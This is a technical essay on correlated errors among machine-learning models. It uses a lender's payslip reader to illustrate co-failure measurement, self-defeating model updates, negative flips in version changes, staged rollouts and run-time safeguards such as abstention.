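The general result comes from work at NASA on aircraft software, where several teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine all the programs that different teams might write for one task. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of its difficulty. If two programs are picked independently, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

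P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the square of the mean error rate, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. For the lender's readers it is

0.95 × (0.015 − 0.03)² + 0.05 × (0.315 − 0.03)² = 0.0043,

and adding 0.0009 gives the 0.52% in the table.

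Two teams that never communicate can still write programs whose errors are dependent. Eckhardt and Lee compare the programs to two coins that don't affect each other but each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, because the same condition affects both.

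The formula describes an average pair, and a particular pair can fail together less often. If the second reader were 97% accurate on every type of payslip, the number of applications on which both readers fail would again be 90. For two readers with different weaknesses, the variance becomes a covariance, which is negative if one reader is strong where the other is weak. A second reader's accuracy on irregular payslips therefore matters more than its overall accuracy when the lender chooses one.

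Voting has the same limitation. A majority vote of three readers like the lender's would be wrong on about 63 ordinary payslips a year, compared with 1,425 for one reader. On irregular payslips, the number would fall only from 1,575 to 1,176. If each reader were wrong on 60% of some type of payslip, a majority of three would be wrong on 65%, so voting would increase errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

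### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

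Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. In early analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom is an unlikely explanation.

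The experiment used one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that several versions may still be worth having, but that their combined reliability may be lower than if they failed independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs at low cost. Versions from a single language model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

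### The co-failure rate as a ceiling

The co-failure rate, written β, is the share of inputs on which every model in a set is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses it to calculate an upper limit on the gain from combining models. A router sends each input to one model, a vote picks the most common answer, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the first model's confidence is low. All three return an answer that one of the models gave. If every model is wrong, that answer is wrong too, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

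For the lender's two readers, the accuracy ceiling is 99.5% overall but 90.1% on irregular payslips. Even a perfect router would get 9.9% of those payslips wrong, nearly five times the lender's 2% limit. A person who reads the payslip can do better, because the ceiling applies only to answers the models produce.

Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them answered, so β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model scored 83.6%, and a combination of the models could score at most 94.8%.

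The gap of 11 points is the most that a router could add, and real routers may add much less. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four ways of choosing a model for each question. One achieved 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance, and the others achieved none. Apparently, the wording of a question was little help in predicting which model would be right.

### Why pairwise correlations can't fix the joint rate

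The pairwise error correlations that people often look at when combining models do not determine β when there are three or more models. The table adapts Chen's proof to three models, A, B and C, and four equally common questions.

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is zero in case 1 and 25% in case 2.

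To get from pairs to β, a statistician has to assume how the errors combine. A common choice is the Gaussian copula. It gives each model a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve, and counts the model as wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. The statistician sets the correlation between each pair's scores to match how often those two models fail together. Fitted to Chen's 67 models, the copula predicted a β of 2.3%, or seven or eight problems instead of the actual 17.

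Chen's explanation is that some questions make all the models fail. If 0.2% of payslips are photographs too blurred to read, for example, β can't fall below 0.2% however many readers the lender buys. Unless the correlations are perfect, the copula's prediction has no such floor and keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. Chen checked this by applying a simpler copula, which uses one average correlation, to random subsets of the models. The prediction is exact by construction for two models, but with all 67 the real rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

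The type of correlation also matters. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks instead of the correlation between hidden scores, which made the real rate appear to be 32 times the prediction. A reviewer who sees a very large gap should check for the same mistake.

### How firm the finding is

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used a Gaussian copula to model the errors that language models share. They asked 12 models to judge 8,366 medical statements true or false, then fitted the copula to pairs of models. Its predictions of how often one, two, three or more models would be wrong on the same statement closely matched the observed frequencies.

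Pool size probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since Chen's gap is smaller for smaller pools. The comparisons also differ, as Chen looked only at the rarest outcome, while Turkmen and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of shared errors, where a doubling of that outcome could be hard to see.

Chen's estimate depends on 17 problems. The 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 runs from 1.7 to 3.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. If five of the 17 problems had wrong keys, β would be 3.6%. To guard against this in a test on programming problems, Chen kept only those whose published solution passed the marking program. All 18 models failed on 5 of those 63 problems, again more than the copula predicted, although five is a very small number.

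The form of the question had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions by multiple choice, they never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the options from the same set of questions, 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79 with complete results (12.7%). Luck explains part of the difference, because 18 models guessing at random among four options would all miss only 0.6% of the time. The free answers were also harder to mark, and the rate of shared failure ranged from 4% to 24% depending on how many of five judging models had to accept an answer. A document reader has no list of options, so multiple-choice results could lead a lender to underestimate how common shared failures are.

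The two papers agree that adding models eventually stops helping. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if every model has error rate ε and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of even the best combination can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. With an error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.55, the limit is about 18%, however many models take part.

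### Errors in common across suppliers

Buying models from different companies prevents shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

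Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This may be partly due to the questions, since strong models that have ruled out the obviously wrong options may be left with the same tempting wrong answer.

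Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer can use the same test when vendors won't say what their products are built on. Near-identical mistakes are good evidence of a common origin and would justify replacing the question mark on the lender's dependency graph with a dashed line.

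Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, also report substantial error correlations in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), particularly among models with similar algorithms, training data or base models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The forecasting correlations probably overstate the models' shared defects, because when an event that everyone reasonably thought unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

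Measuring shared failures takes labelled data, so a way to predict them without it would help buyers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict them from how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of the result that depended only on length and the mix of characters.

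Pairs of models that wrote less alike also chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten separate tests. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was only −0.22, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. It was about half as strong when the researchers used a better measure of meaning. They also took majority votes from groups of five models chosen to write differently, which gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Comparing how models write could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the effect is too small for this to replace a test on the buyer's own inputs.

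### People whom every model fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* measured shared failures in products on sale between 2020 and 2022. For each of three tasks, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows four of their 11 datasets. The expected rate of all three systems failing together is the product of their error rates.

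| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong: expected | All three wrong: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in photographs of faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Food-delivery reviews | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

In many of the datasets, the co-failure rate was about half the error rate of the best system. So when that system failed a customer, both competitors would often have failed them too.

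The researchers checked whether varying difficulty could explain this, using a model with one group of easy inputs and one of hard inputs. The model fit the data only if about a quarter of inputs had an error rate around 3.5 times the average. But inputs that every product gets wrong aren't necessarily hard for people. On faces, co-failure was more common when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but it also happened when nearly all of them agreed. Similarly, the lender's staff can read the irregular payslips.

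Improvements did little for the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, inputs that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. In one year, Amazon's system corrected its errors on 78 food-delivery reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on another 78 that both competitors already got wrong.

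The study also included 656 photographs of skin lesions. Compared with what would be expected if their errors were independent, two diagnostic models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Two dermatologists made the same mistakes as each other even more often than the models did, but with no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing people with models could therefore reduce shared errors overall but concentrate the remaining ones on one group.

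Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that software providers may not know that their systems all fail the same people.

### One good model or several different ones

Suppose three lenders each receive the same 100,000 applications. If they all use the first lender's reader, it misreads the payslips of the same 3,000 applicants at every lender. If they use three different readers with the same weak slice, and the errors are independent within each type of payslip, about 157 applicants have their payslips misread by all three readers and about 7,600 by at least one.

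The lenders make 9,000 errors in total either way. Using different models spreads those errors over more people. This is better when one correct decision is enough, as when a person refused by one lender can go to another. It is worse when a single error causes harm, as when three models handle the same application and all have to be right.

Standardising on one model also makes sense when it is clearly better than the rest. Chen took votes among every trio of 15 models. On a hard test, the vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. A single model also takes less work to test, and an organisation has to repair each blind spot it finds only once.

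The case for diversity is stronger when the models are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best model. The mixed group scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points. Turkmen and colleagues found a smaller gain on medical statements. Five models chosen for the information they added had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate, several of which came from OpenAI.

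Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers advertised the same job and all used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% still got none. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% would get none. Some applicants may not suit the job, so the 20% may include people who were rightly rejected.

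When the researchers let each employer fill one post and applicants choose among offers, a single shared model had advantages for applicants. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better on average, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one also helped less. It roughly doubled the chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase under random rankings. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those recent models were more accurate than the average of the 20 models, although their errors were also more alike.

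A lender choosing a second reader should therefore look for one that is about as accurate as the first but fails on different payslips. If none exists, it would do better to keep one reader and use the money to pay staff to read the irregular payslips. A different brand name is weak evidence of different failures, so the lender has to measure how often both readers fail on the same payslips.

### Measuring co-failure by slice

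To measure how often two vendors' products fail together, somebody has to run both on the same inputs. Separate reports from the vendors can't show this, even if each report covers the right slices of the data.

1. List the models whose joint failure would matter. For models with different tasks, such as the risk and fraud models, use the applicant as the unit and define a wrong result for each model. (For models in sequence, correcting one model's output and rerunning the rest is more informative.)
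2. Build one common test set with enough examples of each important slice. Have people, not another model, record the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their answers right when it makes the same mistake.
3. Run every model on every input, with the settings used in practice. Count a missing answer as a failure or report it separately, but don't drop the input. Chen's free-answer science test left out questions that some models didn't finish, and these were harder than the rest.
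4. Fill in a failure matrix, as in the study of commercial systems, and add columns for the slice and for whether the wrong answers match.
5. In each slice, calculate every model's error rate, the co-failure rate and its interval. Multiply the error rates to get the co-failure rate expected if errors are independent within the slice.
6. Read every input on which all the models failed. Correct any wrong answer keys, then look for a common property.
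7. Weight the slices by their share of real applications to get an overall rate.

Suppose the lender runs both readers on the payslips from its earlier tests and gets these results.

| Payslips | Tested | First reader wrong | Second reader wrong | Both wrong: expected | Both wrong: observed | Both wrong, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,900 | 29 | 29 | 0.4 | 1 | 50 |
| Irregular | 920 | 290 | 290 | 91 | 138 | 750 |

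The total is about 800 a year, well above 518. Both readers fail on 138 irregular payslips, compared with the 91 expected if their errors were independent within that slice, so some irregular payslips must be harder than others for both. If staff found that most of the 138 list two employers, they could put payslips with two employers in a separate slice and confirm the weakness on new examples.

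If the readers gave the *same* wrong income on 90 of the 138, about 490 irregular payslips a year would pass unnoticed even though staff check every disagreement. That figure is the best guide to how much protection the second reader gives, and a bank can report it when supervisors ask about aggregate risk.

The estimate for ordinary payslips is much less certain. One joint failure in 1,900 payslips is compatible with anything from about 1 to 280 joint failures a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,300 randomly chosen payslips with no joint failures to show that both readers fail together on fewer than 90 in 100,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

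The lender should repeat the measurement whenever either vendor changes its reader. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. If both vendors use the same payslips to correct their readers, each reader may improve, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more than before.

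## Updating one model without harming those that depend on it

Suppose the new payslip reader described earlier is an update to the one the lender already uses. It is slightly more accurate overall but five points worse on irregular payslips. Before installing it, the lender needs to know how it would affect the three downstream models.

### Self-defeating improvements

When an upstream model changes, engineers can retrain the downstream models on its new output. This often works, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that it can fail. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves a model on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model.

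To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable loss into parts. Let L be the expected loss of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained, and L\* the lowest loss that any system could reach on the same task. Between them are L_v, the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach using this upstream model's output, and L_H, the lowest that a downstream model *of the chosen type* could reach with it. Then

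L − L\* = (L_v − L\*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H).

L_v − L\* is the upstream error, the loss that no downstream model could avoid given what it receives. It can rise when the upstream model is tested on the wrong measure. If the lender scores its reader on how many incomes are exactly right, a version with fewer but much larger mistakes will pass, and the income model will do worse. It can also rise when the upstream model improves on the wrong inputs or distinctions. In one of the paper's examples, a model gets better at separating cats from dogs by producing nearly identical output for every dog, which leaves a downstream model with little information for identifying breeds.

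L_H − L_v is the downstream approximation error. It rises when the upstream output gets better in a way that the chosen type of downstream model can't use. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places each example at a point on a plane, and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. An update moves the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes at those positions requires a curve, so the straight line makes more mistakes.

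The downstream estimation error, L − L_H, comes from limited training data and imperfect training. In a second illustration, the downstream model can draw a curve but has only six training examples. After the upstream update, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

An engineer can use these terms to look for a remedy. If a more flexible downstream model restores the lost performance, the problem was approximation, and if more training data restores it, the problem was estimation. If neither helps, the updated model's output probably lacks something the downstream task needs, and the engineer may have to reject the update.

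### Mistakes that cancel

When two upstream models feed one downstream model, part of the upstream error arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other does. Wu and colleagues call this part upstream compatibility error.

In a hypothetical system, one model identifies which hand a parent is raising in a photograph, and another identifies which hand a child is raising. A third model receives only these two outputs and determines whether both people raised the same hand. One photograph in ten is a mirrored selfie, on which both upstream models swap left and right. The two mistakes cancel, so the third model is always correct.

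Engineers then correct the parent model, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. The third model is now wrong on every mirrored photograph, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the third model doesn't help, because the two upstream models' answers don't show which photographs are mirrored. The engineers would have to correct both upstream models together.

Compatibility error can also rise when an improved model gives the same answers as another model that feeds the same downstream model, because the downstream model loses the information it got from their differences. Wu and colleagues suggest this could happen with one model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement and another that predicts whether they will buy the product. The two models learn from closely related data because people have to click before they can buy.

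### A better depth model

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind used in self-driving cars. An upstream model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the pictures. Software converts disparity into distance with the formula distance = C/disparity, where the constant C depends on the cameras. Separate downstream models use the distances to find cars and pedestrians.

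The old upstream model was trained to minimise distance errors, and the new one to minimise disparity errors. In testing, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers trained the downstream detectors separately for each version and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms (100 is perfect).

| Task and detector | With old depth model | With new depth model |
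|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on those within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on those within 20 metres | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection probably got worse because of upstream error. If C is 400, a point with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and an error of 1 in the disparity changes the estimated distance by about 25 centimetres. A point with a disparity of 8 is 50 metres away, and the same error changes the estimate by 6 or 7 metres. Training the old model on distance therefore gave more weight to faraway points. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

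This can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. Wu and colleagues think the noise made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which would be a downstream approximation or estimation error. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the new depth model than with the old one.

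For Point-RCNN, this change in training only undid the damage (34.20, against 34.42 originally), but Frustum PointNet improved from 43.02 to 46.14. The tables give no margins of error, so the drop of about one point for cars could be partly due to chance, although it appeared with both detectors.

### Negative flips

An update can also make a model worse for some people while improving its average performance. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the cases that the old version got right, so published rates are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

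The change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of cases. Accuracy can therefore change little even when many cases flip in both directions. The lender's update might produce these results over a year.

| Payslips | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change | Share of old version's correct readings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 760 | 285 | +475 | 0.3% |
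| Irregular | 150 | 400 | −250 | 11.7% |
| All | 910 | 685 | +225 | 0.7% |

The reader gets 225 more payslips right, but the lender's decisions may still get worse. If misreadings change loan decisions as often as in the earlier substitution test (about 40% of the time on irregular payslips and 10% on ordinary ones), they will affect about 830 decisions a year, up from 780. Retraining the income model won't recover a second job that the reader missed.

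Developers can reduce negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating another model, and ensembles, which combine several models. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that an adjustment that protects a model's performance on categories it already knows may make it worse at newly added ones. The lender can't retrain a reader it bought, but it can ask the vendor for flip rates by slice.

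### When a supplier changes a language model

A language model's answers vary between runs, so one changed answer is weak evidence that an update has made it worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

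The researchers compared each pair of versions on three tests, covering knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six the newer version did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. These rates may be higher than in routine work, because the researchers chose tests on which the models still had room to change.

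Asking each question only once would have been misleading. Of the 202 reliable declines across the nine comparisons, single runs showed only 87 as a change from right to wrong, and they showed another 88 such changes where there was no reliable decline.

Some of the losses were in formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a downstream program that requires an exact format could stop working.

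Sheng and Lu found negative flips in smaller models whose parameters are public. When Qwen2 was updated to Qwen2.5, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 8.2 points, but the new version got 27.4% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly wrong. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old version was right on only a third of the questions. On school mathematics, where the old version was right far more often, accuracy rose by 9.2 points and the new version missed only 4.2% of the questions that the old one had answered correctly.

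How many earlier successes an update loses also depends on what the downstream model needs. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced a keyword search with newer search models that find passages for a language model to read. On questions that require facts from several articles, the newer models found no relevant passage for 1.9% to 2.4% of the questions where the old search had found at least one. They missed at least one relevant passage for 12.3% to 17.3% of the questions where the old search had found them all. Only some of these failures led to worse answers, so testing the search alone could not have shown the effect on answers.

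### Releasing a new version

The lender can limit the risk of an update by testing and releasing it in stages.

1. Compare the versions by slice. Run both on the same labelled payslips and count the flips. On 920 irregular payslips, the lender would expect about 74 newly wrong and 28 newly right, a loss of 5 points with a margin of about 2. Testing the versions on different payslips would double the margin.
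2. Rerun the downstream tests. Feed the new output into the existing downstream models, as in component substitution, and then into retrained ones. The results show whether retraining is necessary and whether it is enough. Include any undeclared consumers that the access logs reveal.
3. Run the new version beside the old one without acting on its answers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software, calls this teeing. The copy must not write to the customer database or send letters.
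4. Release the new version to a few applicants, chosen at random, and compare their results with everyone else's over the same period. A comparison of one week with the next could confuse the update with a change in who applied.
5. Keep a way back. Store the old reader together with the downstream models trained for it, and decide beforehand which results would make the lender return to them.

When a model writes free text, people can check only a small share of its answers in the first step. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used a limited number of human judgements to calibrate automated scores, then used those scores to choose a replacement model for a question-answering service with 5.3 million interactions a month. They checked correctness, refusals and style.

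The third step takes the lender little time because staff need to read only the payslips on which the versions disagree, which would include every flip. Four weeks of applications would produce between about 120 and 280 disagreements, or four to nine hours' work at two minutes each.

The small release in the fourth step limits the damage from a bad version. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them raises the overall error rate to 1%. A rise that small is easy to miss, so Google recommends measuring each version separately. It also helps to process each case with the same set of versions from start to finish. Otherwise the lender might pass an income from the new reader to an income model trained for the old one.

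A small release is a poor way to find a weak slice. If 5% of applicants got the new reader for four weeks, it would read about 385 payslips, 19 of them irregular. The lender would expect seven misread irregular payslips instead of six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The release is more likely to reveal crashes, missing output and other faults that the tests did not reproduce.

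Restoring the old version doesn't reverse decisions the lender has already made. Staff would have to use the stored inputs and model versions to find the affected applicants, then reconsider their cases.

### Keeping the old version

On these figures, the lender should stop after the second step and keep the old reader for now. This means giving up 475 extra correct readings of ordinary payslips a year, but it avoids about 50 changed decisions. If the lender could tell ordinary payslips from irregular ones before choosing a reader, using the new reader for ordinary payslips and the old one for irregular ones would be better than using either alone, with an accuracy of almost 97.5%.

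Freezing makes less sense if the old version has a security fault or a serious weakness that the update fixes. Its drawbacks also tend to grow, because an organisation that skips several updates eventually has to make one large change. Google advises releasing small changes, which are easier to reverse.

Suppliers can also withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews.

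Kim studied how open-source projects replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the old model had shut down. Reviewers classed only 40% of these late replacements as repairs to a working service, and some of the applications were not in active use, so the 82% figure is not the share of applications that broke. In the case where developers had a year's notice, only about 13% of replacements were late, but developers also had to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead.

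In about 8% of the replacements that reviewers confirmed, the failure had been silent. One dog-breed identification program labeled every dog a golden retriever because its code hid the error caused by the retired model. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression test, so many teams may have switched models without checking what got worse.

The lender should therefore start testing a replacement when the vendor announces the retirement. If the old reader disappears before the tests are finished, the lender could follow the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks that urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. The guidance suggests explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the lender could have staff read irregular payslips until it has tested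 the new reader on them.

### Training the models together

Joint training adjusts an upstream model using the errors of the models downstream. It can help when the upstream model's own test measures the wrong thing. For example, training a depth model partly on the cars a detector misses would encourage it to stay accurate at long range. But downstream models can have conflicting requirements. In the driving experiment, the car detector needed good depth estimates far away, while the pedestrian test counted only people nearby, so someone would have to decide how much weight to give each task.

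Wu and colleagues list several reasons why joint training is often impractical. A cloud provider may own one of the models, or the training data may sit in different data centres. Some models need retraining every few hours and others far less often. An upstream model may have thousands of downstream models. Some common types of model, such as certain decision trees, also can't pass back the necessary training signal.

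The lender can't train its reader jointly with its other models, because the vendor controls it. It could train its income and risk models together, but the income model might then learn to produce whatever number best predicts repayment. That number might no longer reflect what the applicant can afford, and staff would find it harder to check. If the lender wants staff to keep checking it, the lender should train the two models separately and test every new income model with the risk model before release.

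## Refusing, checking and falling back at run time

The lender has kept its old document reader, which still misreads about three in ten irregular payslips. Until somebody repairs the reader, safeguards around it can stop some misread incomes from affecting decisions. The lender has to choose a threshold for each safeguard, and every safeguard lets some mistakes through.

### Format and range

The simplest safeguards are fixed rules about what an income can look like. A program can reject a file it can't open, an income that isn't a number, or a monthly income outside set limits. *Planning for Mistakes* calls such rules guardrails. They often involve no machine learning, so they keep working when a model fails. For example, a pressure sensor can stop a train's doors from trapping a passenger the camera system missed.

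To set the limits, the lender could take the correct incomes from past applications and choose a range that excludes 0.5% of them. With 400 applications per working day, staff would then check about two correct but unusual incomes a day. The limits could be narrower for large loans, where a mistake costs more.

A range check would catch the £240,000 income mentioned earlier, but not £1,800 in place of £2,400. A rule that compares several figures can catch some errors that a range check misses. If gross pay minus deductions doesn't equal net pay, the reader has probably misread a digit. But this rule won't catch a missed second job, because the figures for the first job still add up.

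### Unfamiliar inputs

A model may perform badly on inputs unlike its training data. A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each new payslip with a reference collection, for instance by measuring the distance from its embedding to that of the tenth-nearest payslip. If the distance is above a threshold, the payslip goes to staff. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this novelty rejection. Simpler checks can detect known problems, such as a photograph that is too dark or blurred.

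The lender can't see the vendor's training data, so it would have to use its own past payslips as the reference. A threshold that passed 99% of normal payslips would give staff about four false alarms a day. A lower one would catch more strange payslips but also raise more false alarms.

The detector might catch a payslip in a new format, but it would probably miss most of the irregular ones, because the lender receives 5,000 of those a year and the collection would contain many of them. Restricting the collection to payslips that the reader got right would not help much, since about 68% of the irregular ones would still qualify. Inputs from other blind spots can look familiar too. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain may look much like any other chest X-ray.

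### Abstention at low confidence

Many models give each answer a confidence score. A system can use this score to abstain, which means withholding any answer that scores below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it still answers.

The lender can set the threshold by comparing costs. If a misreading does £40 of harm and a staff check costs £1, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1/40, so staff should see any payslip with a confidence score below 97.5%. If a misreading does £100 of harm, the threshold rises to 99%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right. Scores can be calibrated on average and still be far too high for irregular payslips.

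A hospital might instead start from a safety target. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (Burns, 2026) describes a method from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham that finds where a model is reliable enough to rule a disease in or out. Cases that fall between, in the "Gray Zone", go to a person. When the researchers compared two approved cancer-screening models, the one with better performance metrics was less safe under the strictest requirements.

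Like most other safeguards, abstention can fail because a model is often confident in its blind spot. When the reader misses a second job, it may have read the first job's £1,800 from sharp print. Its confidence score reflects how clearly it could read that figure, not whether it overlooked another. If the lender withholds only the least confident 5% of answers, this error may therefore get through.

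| Payslips | Answers withheld | Mistakes among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,300 | 1,000 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Irregular | 700 | 250 | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| All | 5,000 | 1,250 | 97% | 98.2% |

Average accuracy has improved, but almost all the benefit has gone to ordinary payslips. Among the payslips the reader still answers, an irregular one is now 66 times as likely as an ordinary one to be misread, up from 21 times. If fewer than about 220 of the 700 answers withheld on irregular payslips had been wrong, accuracy on the remaining irregular payslips would have fallen.

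### Abstention and gaps between groups

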